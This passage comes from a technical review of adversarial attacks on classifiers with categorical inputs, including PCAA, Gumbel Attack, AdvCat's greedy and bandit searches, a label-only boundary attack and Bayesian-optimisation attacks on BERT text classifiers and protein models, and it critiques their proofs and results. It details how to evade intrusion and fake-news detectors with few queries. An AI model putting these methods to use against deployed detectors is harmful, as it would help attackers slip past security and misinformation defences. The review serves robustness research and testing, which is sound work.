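| PCAA | 77.5%, 6.64 | 94.6%, 6.54 | 61.5%, 8.91 | 87.4%, 8.92 | 71.8%, 1.62 | 84.7%, 1.39 |

PCAA did best on the intrusion reports, where M is largest. With five changes, its success rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than the one-pass attack's, and it ran 6.6 times as fast (more than seven times, according to the paper's text). PCAA's running time hardly depends on the budget. The full search would have taken about 26 days per report for three changes, because each extra change multiplies the number of combinations by 1,103.

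On the gene fragments, which have only five values per position, the one-pass attack was faster than PCAA at every budget and more successful at budgets of one and two. At larger budgets, PCAA's success rate was one to two points higher. The attack that combines a gradient with a single pass is the fastest in every column, so PCAA can only beat it on success rate. On the intrusion reports, PCAA's success rate was 12 to 19 points higher.

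He and colleagues argue that PCAA can find stronger attacks than greedy searches because it considers the whole space of changes. The results support this claim only against the one-pass attack, which PCAA beat in 12 of 15 comparisons. The full search beat PCAA in 10 of the 11 comparisons where it finished.

The one exception is odd because, with a budget of one, the full search tries every possible single change to a news article, so no other attack should do better. Yet PCAA succeeded on 47.3% of the articles and the full search on 41.2%. One possible reason is that the full search returns only the change with the highest loss, while PCAA succeeds if any of its draws fools the classifier. With several topics, the change that most lowers the correct topic's score may still leave that topic ahead of the others, while a different change raises a wrong topic above it. It is unclear whether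 this explains the six-point gap, and the attacks may also have used different articles or replacement characters.

The test set sizes are also uncertain. He and colleagues write that the intrusion data has 242,467 instances, the number of devices from which Wang and colleagues collected reports, but later write that the intrusion and gene data have no more than 1,000 samples each. With 1,000 inputs, PCAA's 0.7-point lead on news articles with five changes would be well within chance variation.

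There is no direct comparison of PCAA with OMPGS or FEAT, the stronger gradient-guided attacks on intrusion reports. Bao and colleagues reported that FEAT succeeded on 92% of reports with five changes in 0.28 seconds, compared with 94.6% in 6.54 seconds for PCAA. The attacks can't be ranked by these success rates because the classifiers differed, and the test reports and computers may have too. But the gap in running time is large enough to justify a direct test.

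### Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack

The one-pass attack in these experiments is a slower version of Greedy Attack, which Yang and colleagues describe in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*. Greedy Attack ranks the features by testing each one once with a neutral value, such as the padding at the end of a text. It therefore needs only the 5,530 evaluations counted earlier to make five changes to an intrusion report, instead of 27,575. At the measured speed, it would have taken about 9 seconds, not much longer than PCAA, but ranking features with a neutral value might lower its success rate.

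Gumbel Attack uses the same relaxation as PCAA but learns from many inputs instead of starting over on each one. Yang and colleagues train one network to predict which features matter in an input and another to predict the best replacement values. They train both networks using Gumbel-Softmax samples at a fixed temperature of 0.5. To select k features, the attack draws k relaxed samples over all the features and gives each feature its largest weight from any sample. After training, it changes the top-ranked features to their top-ranked values without querying the classifier.

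Training the two networks normally requires the classifier's gradients and a set of inputs similar to those the attacker will change. The 2018 version of *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* also describes training them from confidence scores alone, by teaching them to imitate Greedy Attack's rankings. PCAA needs no training set, but it must repeat its whole optimisation for every input.

Learning in advance made Gumbel Attack faster but less effective. It was the fastest method Yang and colleagues tested, even counting its training time, spread over the test inputs. But in the 2018 version, changing two words per film review lowered a classifier's accuracy by 25% with Gumbel Attack and by 75% with Greedy Attack. Gumbel Attack also requires the number of changes to be fixed before training. On film reviews, however, its changes worked about as well against two networks it had not trained on,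 while Greedy Attack's changes lost some of their effect.

### Where the relaxation can mislead the attacker

The smooth draws can fool the classifier even if no real category does. In the earlier one-feature example, the current value had an embedding of 0, the only alternative had an embedding of 3, and the margin was positive at 1. A mixture with one third of its weight on the alternative has an embedding of exactly 1, so Gumbel-Softmax can lead the attacker to probabilities that look successful although both real values fail. Lowering the temperature brings the draws closer to real categories but makes the gradients noisier.

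*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier attack that also optimises a table of probabilities with Gumbel-Softmax and has the same problem. Some drawn texts may fail even after a successful optimisation, so the attack keeps drawing until one works or it reaches a limit. With this redrawing, it cut the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language network, from 95.1% to 2.5% on news articles. The attack is specific to language because it penalises text that reads badly or strays from the original meaning, instead of limiting the number of changes.

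PCAA's objective can also favor a table that never produces a successful draw over one that sometimes does, because it rewards a high average loss, while the attack needs only one success. Suppose there are two classes, and every input drawn from one table gives the correct class a score of 0.51. The average loss is 0.67, but no draw succeeds. With another table, a tenth of the draws give the correct class a score of 0.01 and the rest give it 0.90. The average loss is lower, at 0.56, but 100 draws would almost certainly include a success.

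Gradient steps can stop at a poor solution as well. Consider again the two changes that each lower the margin from −0.4 to −0.5 but together raise it to +0.2. If each happens independently with probability p, the average margin is

−0.4 − 0.2p + 0.8p².

This falls until p reaches 1/8 and then rises. An attacker who follows the gradient from a higher p finds the pair, which greedy search misses, while one who starts lower moves back to the original input. If every action in an intrusion report starts with the same probability, that probability is only 0.0009. The printed algorithm for PCAA doesn't specify the starting table, which could determine whether the attack finds such pairs.

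PCAA requires white-box access to a network that can process mixtures of categories, so it can't directly attack a service that returns only scores or labels. An attacker could still run PCAA on a surrogate and try the inputs it samples on the real target. Guo and colleagues did this with their own attack and needed only the target's predicted labels. In the tests by He and colleagues, PCAA always had full access to the classifier.

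## AdvCat and a label-only attack: working from the model's answers alone

FEAT and PCAA need the classifier's gradients, which a company selling access to its model has good reason to keep secret. Orsini and colleagues propose AdvCat, a testing service that needs only the model's predictions and confidence scores.

### Testing a classifier without knowing what the data mean

AdvCat searches for changes that fool the classifier and reports how far accuracy falls and how many queries and seconds the search took. It works only with the integer codes the owner substituted for the category values.

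The search is domain-agnostic because the tester sees only codes and so has no use for synonym lists or rules about intrusions. The same program therefore runs on both news articles and network logs.

The codes also keep the tester from judging whether a changed input is possible and whether the new prediction is wrong. Only the owner can check, by decoding the changed inputs. The codes protect privacy less well than Orsini and colleagues suggest, at least for text. If a word has the same code everywhere, the tester can try to guess words from how often their codes occur, as codebreakers do with simple substitution ciphers.

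The owner can limit the search in advance by supplying a list of permitted replacements. Orsini and colleagues did this in their fake-news tests. Paraphrasing tools generated the alternatives for each word or sentence, and AdvCat was given only the number assigned to each one, so the search drew on knowledge of language only through the list.

### Two cheaper searches

AdvCat's most thorough option is FSGS, the stepwise greedy search of Wang and colleagues. Stochastic greedy search (SGS) works the same way but considers only r features in each round, drawn at random from those it has not yet selected.

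The third option, upper confidence bound search (UCBS), is a bandit method that doesn't use gradients. It first tries the possible changes one at a time, then in each later round changes the feature with the highest upper confidence bound. Its rule is simpler than the one in Bao and colleagues' FEAT and has no variance bonus. The reward is the highest score of any wrong class.

The table applies the stated query formulas to the two earlier examples, with r set to a quarter of the features. M is the number of alternative values, and t counts the rounds from 0.

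| Search | Stated number of queries | Intrusion report, 5 rounds | Malware report, 14 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSGS | Σ (N − t) × M × 2ᵗ | 575,000 | 82 million |
| SGS | Σ r × M × 2ᵗ | 171,000 | 20 million |
| UCBS | N × M + T | 22,045 | 5,014 |

Doubling M roughly doubles all three counts. Doubling N has the same effect on FSGS and UCBS, but doesn't change the SGS count if r stays the same. Each extra round roughly doubles the total for either greedy search and adds a single query to UCBS. SGS therefore helps when N is large, but its count still grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

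A small sample can miss the feature that matters. Suppose one of the 20 logs determines the outcome and each round samples r = 5 logs. The first sample includes that log a quarter of the time, and about 19% of five-round searches never test it. A small sample would weaken the attack much less on the malware reports, where Bao and colleagues found that all the signatures had similar effects.

UCBS makes nearly all its queries before it first uses the bandit rule to make a choice. Bayesian optimisation is meant to avoid such a full pass by predicting the scores of untested inputs.

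### What the utility analysis proves

Orsini and colleagues describe AdvCat as "provably optimal". Their case rests on two theorems about the greedy searches and a regret bound for UCBS.

The first theorem gives a lower bound on the submodularity ratio γ for any classifier whose scores have bounded curvature. Earlier proofs required non-negative weights, so this would cover far more networks. But the bound uses the length of the gradient and ignores whether its entries are positive or negative, which matters when a change is all or nothing. Suppose there are two classes, and two indicators a and b add

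−0.1(a + b) + 0.1(a² + b²) + 0.15ab

to the wrong class's score. Turning on either indicator alone gains nothing, while turning on both gains 0.15, so γ is 0. The curvature is bounded and always upward, and for such scores the theorem's formula gives a γ above 0.

The second theorem assumes that γ is known and limits how far the search can fall short of the best attack. For FSGS, it states that

|margin reached| ≤ e^(−γ) + (1 − e^(−γ)) × |best possible margin|.

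The absolute values make sense only if both attacks fail, because both margins are then negative and a smaller size means a nearer miss. If the best attack succeeds, the printed limit gets looser as that attack gets stronger. A version that also covers successful attacks is

margin reached ≥ −e^(−γ) + (1 − e^(−γ)) × best possible margin.

With γ = 1, the best attack must reach a margin of at least +0.58 for this to guarantee that FSGS succeeds. With γ below 0.69, this never guarantees success.

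For SGS, the theorem replaces the share 1 − e^(−γ) with (1 + 1/γ)⁻², which is at most a quarter. Even if γ were 1 and the best attack reached the maximum margin of +1, the corrected bound would guarantee a margin of only −0.5, at which the input is still classified correctly.

The SGS bound was also proved for a different algorithm. Orsini and colleagues take it from *Weakly Submodular Maximization Beyond Cardinality Constraints* (2017), which analyses a randomised greedy search. As *Weakly Submodular Function Maximization Using Local Submodularity Ratio* (2020) explains, that search finds the k best candidates and picks one of them at random, whereas SGS draws candidates at random and picks the best. The difference matters when the sample is small. For example, with 1,000 features of which only one has any effect, a budget of one change, and r = 1, SGS gains on average 0.1% of what the best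 attack gains. The theorem guarantees 25%, since γ is 1 here.

A suitable guarantee does exist. Khanna, Elenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Scalable Greedy Feature Selection via Weak Submodularity*, analyse a search that picks the best of a random sample, and show that its average gain is at least

(1 − e^(−γ) − δ) × best possible gain,

provided that each sample contains at least N × log(1/δ) ÷ k features, where k is the number of changes and the attacker chooses δ. For five changes to the intrusion report and δ = 0.1, each sample needs 10 of the 20 logs. The guaranteed share is then 53% for γ = 1 and 29% for γ = 0.5, but nothing for γ = 0.1. This sample size grows with N, so SGS can't keep both the guarantee and a query count that does not depend on N.

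The regret bound for UCBS is the standard one for slot machines with fixed average payouts, so drifting rewards undermine it, as they do FEAT's bound. UCBS also divides a feature's total reward by the number of rounds, whereas the standard rule divides it by the number of times the feature was tried. A feature that earned 0.6 in its only trial would have an average of 0.06 after ten rounds, so UCBS underrates features it has rarely tried.

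These gaps matter when a model's owner uses AdvCat to test whether the model is safe. Any successful attack proves a weakness, but a failed search shows that the model is robust only if the search would have found most possible attacks, and the theorems don't establish that.

### Fake-news detectors

Orsini and colleagues tested AdvCat on two collections from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. FakeNewsNet contains full articles, and they used 157 of these for testing. LIAR contains short statements, with 2,551 in the test set. AdvCat could replace up to 35% of the sentences in an article, within an hour, or up to 10% of the words in a statement, within 1,000 seconds.

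The classifiers combined a word embedding (word2vec, GloVe or BERT) with an LSTM, a convolutional network (CNN) or a simple feed-forward network (MLP). The table gives their accuracy before and after each attack.

| Classifier | No attack | FSGS | SGS | UCBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeNewsNet: word2vec, MLP | 92% | 55% | 54% | 57% |
| FakeNewsNet: word2vec, LSTM | 85% | 43% | 44% | 45% |
| FakeNewsNet: BERT, MLP | 82% | 13% | 13% | 19% |
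| FakeNewsNet: BERT, LSTM | 83% | 24% | 25% | 26% |
| LIAR: GloVe, MLP | 59% | 7% | 6% | 12% |
| LIAR: GloVe, LSTM | 57% | 11% | 10% | 17% |
| LIAR: GloVe, CNN | 62% | 8% | 7% | 15% |
| LIAR: BERT, MLP | 59% | 14% | 11% | 21% |
| LIAR: BERT, LSTM | 60% | 14% | 12% | 26% |
| LIAR: BERT, CNN | 61% | 20% | 16% | 33% |

These figures also give success rates if we assume that inputs a classifier already got wrong stay wrong. Under this assumption, FSGS fooled the classifiers on 40% to 84% of the FakeNewsNet articles they had classified correctly, and on 67% to 88% of the LIAR statements they had classified correctly. UCBS fooled them on 38% to 77% of those articles and 46% to 80% of those statements.

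The three searches did about equally well on FakeNewsNet, where one percentage point of accuracy is fewer than two articles. UCBS did clearly worse only on the BERT classifier with an MLP. When Orsini and colleagues raised the budget to 45% of the sentences, UCBS did slightly better than the others on the word2vec MLP, lowering the classifier's accuracy to 45%.

On LIAR, SGS beat FSGS on all six classifiers, although Orsini and colleagues write that FSGS is generally the strongest. FSGS tests every candidate that SGS could draw in the first round, so SGS can do better only in later rounds or if FSGS runs out of time. The time limit is a likely cause of the gap on the BERT classifiers, which take longer to evaluate. But even with double the budget, FSGS left the BERT CNN at 18%, compared with 16% for SGS at the original budget.

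The LIAR results are weak evidence of how the attacks affect useful detectors, because the six LIAR classifiers were close to guessing before any attack. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gets 0.5. The LIAR classifiers had AUCs between 0.46 and 0.56. The FakeNewsNet classifiers are a better test because their AUCs were at least 0.88 before the attacks, which still badly degraded their performance.

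Orsini and colleagues show the query counts and runtimes for these tests as bar charts. UCBS used the fewest queries and the least time, while FSGS used the most of both, about ten times as much as UCBS. Attacks on BERT classifiers took fewer queries than attacks on the other classifiers but more time, because each changed text needs a new BERT embedding.

### DeepLog and false alarms

DeepLog, the intrusion detector in these tests, is an LSTM that reads a window of system logs and predicts the next one. In top-9 mode, it accepts the actual next log if that log is among its nine most likely predictions, and otherwise reports an anomaly. In top-1 mode, it accepts only the most likely log.

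AdvCat could change five of the ten logs in a window, within 60 seconds. On HDFS, a public collection of logs from Amazon servers, FSGS lowered the accuracy of DeepLog's top-9 predictions from 99% to zero, while SGS lowered it to 8.5% and UCBS to 36%. On a security company's logs, all three searches lowered top-9 accuracy from 95% to about 0.5% or less. In top-1 mode, accuracy fell to zero in every case except UCBS on HDFS, where it was 10%.

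A budget of five is generous here, since it lets the attacker replace half of the window DeepLog reads. The actual next log followed from the original window and may be a poor prediction for the altered one, so a detector that changes its answer could be working properly.

Orsini and colleagues also report that attacking 30% of the windows reduced the detection of abnormal sessions to zero or nearly zero. DeepLog flags a session if any of its windows looks abnormal, so the changes must have affected almost every window that would have looked abnormal. A real attacker would have to know which windows those were.

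*Unleashing the Beast*, a follow-up by Orsini, Han and Viet Triem Tong, uses a tighter budget on the same HDFS data. The attacker wants to flood operators with false alarms but may only insert logs, at most two per window, in a random 40% of the windows. Before the attack, DeepLog in top-5 mode raised false alarms on about 0.4% of normal sessions.

| Search | False alarms after the attack | Average queries | Average runtime |
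|---|---|---|---|
| FSGS | 20.0% | 569.7 | 0.578 s |
| SGS | 15.2% | 324.2 | 0.416 s |
| UCBS | 36.7% | 68.5 | 0.010 s |

UCBS was now the most efficient search and the most damaging, although FSGS had beaten it on HDFS in the earlier tests. FSGS first checks every possible single insertion, so UCBS should have an advantage only where one insertion is not enough. The gap of almost 17 points is unlikely to be due to chance with more than 550,000 normal sessions in the test set, and the follow-up doesn't explain it.

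In one successful attack, a server receives and confirms two blocks of data, then records them as stored. The attacker inserts an extra "stored" entry after the first block, and DeepLog reports an anomaly. It is debatable whether this is a false alarm, because the attacker did tamper with the logs. Orsini and colleagues acknowledge that the inserted logs "may not appear in real attacks".

Some of the AdvCat researchers later tried to measure robustness without running attacks, in *Attack-free Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Robustness on Categorical Data* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2024).

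### Finding the decision boundary from labels

AdvCat's searches all choose changes by comparing scores, so none of them works with label-only access.

An attacker can fool an easy target by guessing at random. If one in 100 single changes fools the classifier, this takes about 100 queries on average. But if success requires a particular pair of changes, the attacker can't tell from the labels that the first one was right, and the intrusion report has 230 million possible pairs.

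Label-only attacks on images often solve this problem by working backwards. They start from an input that the classifier gets wrong, however different it is from the original, and move it closer to the original while the label stays wrong. Each label then answers a useful question, namely whether the last step went too far. Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, adapt this idea to tables that mix numbers and categories. Their attack has three stages:

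1. **Expansion.** Make random changes to the original input, and allow larger ones until the label changes. Keep the last input with the correct label and the first with a wrong one.
2. **Bisection.** Test the point halfway between the two inputs, and let it replace whichever of them has the same kind of label. Repeat until the two are close together.
3. **Refinement.** Take the feature that contributes most to the distance from the original and move it a step back towards its original value. Keep the step if the label is still wrong, and continue until no feature can move any further.

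Suppose a bank's classifier rejects a loan application at an income of 40 and approves it at 72. The decision boundary, where the prediction changes, lies between these two incomes. Bisection tests the midpoint, 56, and if the classifier approves the loan there, it tests 48 next. Each test halves the interval containing the boundary, so five tests narrow it from 32 to 1.

In the printed pseudocode, the last stage moves the original input towards the misclassified one and stops at the first success, whereas the text describes moving the misclassified input back towards the original.

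### How the attack orders categories

Bisection needs a halfway point, and there is none between two malicious actions. Kazoom and colleagues therefore create an order using SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the input's features. A feature's SHAP value is the change in the model's output when that feature is revealed, averaged over all the orders in which the features could be revealed one at a time.

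The attack picks features to change with probabilities proportional to the size of their SHAP values, and it treats two categories as neighbours if their SHAP values have similar sizes. For example, suppose the current category has a SHAP value of 0.30, two alternatives have 0.28 and 0.05, and the width of the jump distribution is 0.1. If the category changes, the attack picks the first alternative 96% of the time.

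Using only the size of a SHAP value discards its sign, which is the most useful part. A category with a value of +0.30 supports the current prediction and one with −0.30 opposes it, so swapping the first for the second is a promising attack, but the method treats the two as identical.

Rounding also causes a problem in the refinement stage. Kazoom and colleagues use a step size of 0.1 and round each category to the nearest permitted value after each step. If a feature has only two values, a step one tenth of the way back to the original rounds to the changed value again, so the refinement would never restore that feature, even if the change was unnecessary.

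An attack on purely categorical data could avoid distances by starting from a report that the classifier already puts in another class. It would then restore the original logs one at a time, keeping each restoration that leaves the label wrong. One pass over the intrusion report takes at most 20 queries, whatever M is. However, the attacker needs such a report to start from, and the search may stop with more changes than the budget allows.

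Kazoom and colleagues claim to prove that changing the feature with the largest SHAP value has the greatest effect on the output. The earlier example is a counterexample, because either log 7 or log 12 is enough to make a report urgent. If the relevant action is otherwise rare, each log gets about half the credit for the prediction, but changing either one alone leaves the report urgent. SHAP could still help an attacker here, because it would rank both logs highly, whereas a search that tests single changes would overlook them.

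### Do SHAP values need more than labels?

Kazoom and colleagues state that their attack needs only label queries, with no confidence scores. That is true of the three stages but may not be true of the SHAP values that guide them. In their appendix, an input's SHAP values add up to the model's output, which is a set of scores for most of the classifiers they tested. If they calculated SHAP from those scores, the attack as a whole requires access to them.

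An attacker could calculate SHAP from labels by counting the output as 1 if the classifier predicts the original class and 0 otherwise. This would still need reference data to fill in the features that have not yet been revealed, as well as many queries. An exact calculation covers every subset of the features, 16 for four features and about a million for 20, and averages each over the reference data. Sampling reduces the number of queries, but ranking a feature's values would still require covering every one, and the intrusion report has 22,060 of them.

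Kazoom and colleagues don't report how many queries they used to compute the SHAP values. They report the number of iterations, each of which may involve several queries, so the experiments don't support their claim that the attack needs few queries per input.

The reported success rates also depend on access to a set of examples from the target class, such as training data. They are for the targeted version of the attack, which tries to make the model predict one particular wrong class by steering the input towards the average of those examples.

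### Results on small tables

Kazoom and colleagues attacked eight classifiers on five public data sets, with at most ten iterations per input. The classifiers included decision trees, XGBoost (which combines many trees), the language model RoBERTa, and TabPFN (a network pretrained for tables).

The attack succeeded on every input from the Titanic passenger, tic-tac-toe and balance-scale data sets, taking between 3.3 and 7.6 iterations on average. On credit-card applications and forest types, success rates were between 95.4% and 97.6%, except for RoBERTa without task-specific training, where they were 100%.

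Except on that version of RoBERTa, attacks on the last two data sets averaged exactly 10 iterations. The limit was 10, so every attack must have used all of them. An attack that stops when it succeeds should sometimes finish early, so the program may have checked for success only at the end.

High success rates are less impressive without a limit on the number of changed features. The results include neither that number nor the distance from the original input, so the attack may have changed most of a record. One of the targets also performed poorly before the attack. RoBERTa without task-specific training classified only 22% of tic-tac-toe boards correctly, and because there are two classes, reversing its answers would have given 78% accuracy.

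On two of the data sets, the changes can also alter the correct answer. The balance-scale classifier uses the weights on each side and their distances from the centre to predict which way a scale tips. If the attacker moves a weight and this tips the scale the other way, the changed prediction is correct. The tic-tac-toe classifier predicts whether the first player has won, and changing one square can undo a win.

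None of the five data sets has high-dimensional categorical inputs. The balance-scale data has four numerical features with five values each, so there are 625 possible inputs. A tic-tac-toe board has nine squares with three possible values each, so an attacker could try all 18 single changes and all 144 pairs of changes in 162 queries. The forest data has 54 columns, but 44 of them are yes-no indicators for two categorical features, with 4 and 40 values.

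## Bayesian optimisation on text and protein sequences

Bayesian optimisation searches for the best input to a function that takes a lot of time or other resources to evaluate. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, predicts the function's value at untested inputs, and evaluates the input expected to give the largest improvement. In an evasion attack, the function is the margin and each evaluation is a query, so the attacker needs access to the target model's scores but not its gradients.

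*Query-limited Black-box Attacks to Classifiers* (2017) reported promising early results with Bayesian optimisation but warned that it typically gets worse as the number of dimensions grows. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization*, Shukla, Willmott and colleagues (2019) searched a smaller space of image changes and enlarged each one to full size. At low query limits, their attack used up to 80% fewer queries than earlier ones. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022) adapted Bayesian optimisation to words and amino acids with the Blockwise Bayesian Attack (BBA), described in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*.

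### Choosing the next query

BBA uses a Gaussian process to predict the margin of any untested sequence, with a standard deviation that measures the uncertainty of the prediction. If the sequence resembles a tested one, the predicted margin is close to the one measured for the tested sequence, and the standard deviation is small.

The resemblance comes from a kernel, a function that compares two inputs. In BBA,

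similarity of s and s′ = product of exp(−1/β_i) over all positions i where s and s′ differ.

Identical sequences have a similarity of 1. The number β_i determines how much a difference at position i lowers the similarity, which is multiplied by 0.98 if β_i = 50 and by 0.5 if β_i = 1.44. BBA keeps refitting these numbers to the measured margins, so β_i tends to rise if changes at position i have hardly moved the margin. This technique, automatic relevance determination, updates the ranking of positions throughout the attack, whereas many greedy text attacks rank the words only once, at the start.

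Let K be the table of similarities between the tested sequences, k the list of similarities between the new sequence and each tested one, and y the measured margins. Leaving out a small allowance for noise, the model gives

predicted margin = η + kᵀK⁻¹(y − η), and variance = σ² × (1 − kᵀK⁻¹k),

where η and σ are the mean and standard deviation for a sequence unlike any tested one.

Suppose the attacker has tested two versions of a short review. The original has a margin of −0.4, and replacing word 1 raises it to −0.2. Let η = −0.3 and σ = 0.2, and suppose a difference in word 1 multiplies the similarity by 0.5, while a difference in word 2 multiplies it by 0.98. The attacker can try another synonym for word 1, or keep the first synonym and replace word 2 as well. BBA compares these options by expected improvement, the average amount by which the new margin would beat the best one so far,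 counting a worse result as zero.

| Next query | Predicted margin | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another synonym for word 1 | −0.30 | 0.16 | 0.027 |
| Replace word 2 as well | −0.20 | 0.04 | 0.015 |

BBA picks the other synonym for word 1, although its predicted margin is lower than that of replacing word 2. Word 2 hardly matters, so replacing it would leave the margin near −0.20, while a new synonym for word 1 could do much better or much worse. Under the model, the new synonym has a 3% chance of fooling the classifier, and replacing word 2 has almost none. If word 2 mattered as much as word 1, replacing it would have an expected improvement of 0.047, and BBA would replace it instead.

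### What the kernel can and cannot learn

The kernel only checks whether two values are the same, so the model can learn that word 1 matters but not which synonym to try, because it makes the same prediction for every untested one. This is a minor problem with five synonyms, but a serious one in the intrusion report, where a log could show any of 1,102 other actions.

In *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked*, Doumont, Picheny and colleagues (2025) argue that treating all values as equally different from one another is reasonable when nothing is known about them. They also prove that two popular categorical kernels, which look unrelated, are the same function up to a constant factor. BBA's kernel has this form too. In their experiments, seven kernels from this family and its close relatives performed almost identically, so replacing BBA's kernel with one of the others would probably change little.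 They add that other methods may be better when the attacker knows something about the inputs.

The kernel has one β per position, which makes 20 for the intrusion report. The number of parameters grows much faster in models with a separate parameter for each pair of choices. *Pick Your Poison* (2026), which studies how attackers can tamper with training data, counts 405,451 parameters in such a model for 900 yes-no choices. The same kind of model would need about 243 million for the intrusion report's 22,060 indicators.

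### From one block to the next

The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length, and the time to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of past queries. Fitting it to 1,000 queries takes about 1,000 times as long as fitting it to 100. BBA limits both by working on one part of the sequence at a time:

1. Split the sequence into blocks of 40 words or 20 amino acids. Delete each block in turn to see how far the margin moves, and start with the block that moves it most.
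2. Query some random sequences that differ from the current one only inside this block.
3. Fit the model to the queries made on this block. Among the sequences one change away from the best so far, find the 100 with the highest expected improvement.
4. Query four of these, chosen to be as unrelated as possible according to the model. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the attack succeeds or the block's query limit runs out.
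5. Go on to the next block. After the last one, rank the blocks again by their β values and start another pass.
6. After a success, look for a sequence that still fools the classifier with fewer changes.

A block's query limit is the number of single changes it allows, which is 400 for 40 words with ten alternatives each. If BBA returns to a block that already has more past queries than the limit, it fits the model to a subset of them. It starts with a random past sequence, then repeatedly adds the one that differs most from its nearest neighbour in the subset, so the subset is varied.

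Choosing four unrelated queries in step 4 also raised the success rate. In attacks on an LSTM that classifies news articles, the rate was 83.2%, compared with 74.3% when BBA took the four queries with the highest expected improvement. Under the kernel, untested synonyms for the same word get the same prediction, so the top four will often all be replacements for one word. Choosing unrelated queries spreads them over several words, which may explain the difference.

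### Many changes first, fewer later

BBA has no fixed limit on the number of changes. If each word in a block has nine alternatives, a random sequence in step 2 changes about 90% of the block's words. The attack can therefore succeed quickly but with far too many changes, and most of its work may be removing the excess.

Lee and colleagues measured this on a classifier that assigns proteins to six enzyme classes. The proteins average 411 amino acids.

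| Block size | Success rate | Queries to first success | Positions changed | Queries including step 6 | Positions changed after step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.6% | 186 | 3.5% | 428 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 107 | 6.2% | 272 | 2.1% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 105 | 9.3% | 293 | 2.3% |
| 80 | 100.0% | 57 | 25.1% | 403 | 2.6% |

With blocks of 20, BBA first changes about 38 amino acids and then reduces this to about nine, which takes almost two thirds of its queries. In step 6, BBA uses the Gaussian process to pick sequences that restore a few positions at a time. It stops after a set number of consecutive queries without a further reduction, between 20 and 200 depending on the experiment.

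Starting with many changes can reveal combinations that a greedy search misses, such as the earlier pair, logs 7 and 12, which help only if both change. A random sequence that changes most of the logs will probably change both, and step 6 can then restore the others.

It is unclear how much of BBA's success is due to the statistical model. On short film reviews, the attack needed only 17 to 25 queries on average before step 6, and some of these were random. Lee and colleagues tested the batches, the block size and the reduction step, but not a version that replaces the model's choices with random ones.

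### Results on text and proteins

The text classifiers were LSTMs and several sizes of the pretrained language networks BERT and XLNet. Lee and colleagues drew 500 test inputs from each data set and counted successes only among those the classifier had classified correctly. BBA always had the same replacement lists and query limit as the attack it was compared with. PWWS and TextFooler are greedy attacks, while PSO moves a population of candidate texts towards the best ones found.

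Each cell gives the success rate, the share of positions changed and the average number of queries.

| Data and classifier | Rival | Rival's result | BBA's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, BERT | PWWS | 57.1%, 18.3%, 367 | 77.4%, 17.8%, 217 |
| News articles, BERT | TextFooler | 84.7%, 24.9%, 346 | 96.0%, 18.9%, 154 |
| News articles, BERT | PSO | 67.2%, 21.2%, 65,860 | 70.8%, 15.5%, 5,176 |
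| IMDB film reviews, BERT | PWWS | 97.6%, 4.5%, 1,672 | 99.6%, 4.1%, 449 |
| Yelp reviews, BERT | TextFooler | 93.5%, 11.1%, 461 | 99.8%, 9.6%, 319 |
| Yelp reviews, large BERT | TextFooler | 68.8%, 14.1%, 924 | 93.9%, 11.3%, 548 |
| Proteins, enzyme or not, LSTM | TextFooler | 83.8%, 3.2%, 619 | 99.8%, 2.9%, 285 |
| Proteins, 6 classes, LSTM | TextFooler | 85.8%, 3.0%, 584 | 99.8%, 2.3%, 293 |
| Proteins, 65 classes, LSTM | TextFooler | 89.6%, 2.5%, 538 | 100.0%, 2.0%, 231 |

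BBA changed about seven words in a typical news article, 13 in a Yelp review when it used TextFooler's lists, and 8 to 12 amino acids in a protein. It matched or beat its rivals on all three measures in every comparison, with eight ties on success rate. Six of these ties were with PSO, which makes far more queries, so both attacks probably found nearly every success the replacement lists allowed.

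BBA's lead over PWWS on news articles is too large to be due to chance. BBA fooled BERT on 101 articles where PWWS failed, while PWWS fooled it on only five where BBA failed. On the 262 articles where both succeeded, BBA needed 154 queries on average, compared with 311 for PWWS.

On proteins, much of BBA's reduction in queries probably comes from ranking blocks instead of single positions. TextFooler deletes each element in turn before it changes anything, which takes about 411 of its 538 to 619 queries, while BBA's first ranking takes about 21.

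Step 6 also partly explains why BBA makes fewer changes, since it undoes unnecessary ones, whereas greedy attacks such as PWWS stop at their first success. A fairer test would let the other attacks undo unnecessary changes too.

### Where the replacements come from

BBA's search is domain-agnostic, but every replacement list in these experiments relies on knowledge of the application. The word lists come from WordNet (a dictionary of synonyms), embeddings, or HowNet, which breaks words into units of meaning. For proteins, Lee and colleagues used laboratory data on how much swapping one amino acid for another affects a protein's activity on average.

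The choice of list can matter more than the choice of search method. Against the same BERT news classifier, BBA succeeded on 96.0% of articles with the embedding lists, 77.4% with WordNet and 70.8% with HowNet. The query limits differed, but BBA made by far the most queries with HowNet, so a shortage of queries is unlikely to explain the low success rate there.

These lists do not guarantee that the right answer stays the same. In one Yelp review, BBA changed "best" to "allright", and the classifier's rating went from positive to negative. The new rating is partly reasonable, because the reviewer no longer calls a massage the best ever. Similarly, a swap that is harmless in the average protein may stop a particular enzyme from working.

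Without such lists, BBA would be hard to use on the intrusion report. Its rule would allow 22,040 queries for the single block of 20 logs, the same number needed to test every possible change to one log, and fitting the model to that many results would take about 10¹³ operations. The malware report looks more suitable. Its 5,000 signatures make 125 blocks of 40, and each signature has only one other value, so it does not matter that the kernel treats all replacements alike. Lee and colleagues did not test BBA on either kind of data.

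A kernel based on embeddings could use the result of one replacement to predict the effect of similar ones. *Chatter Attack* (2026) does this in a search for text that makes language models waste computing resources. But the embeddings make the search depend on knowledge of the application again.

### Fewer queries or less computing time

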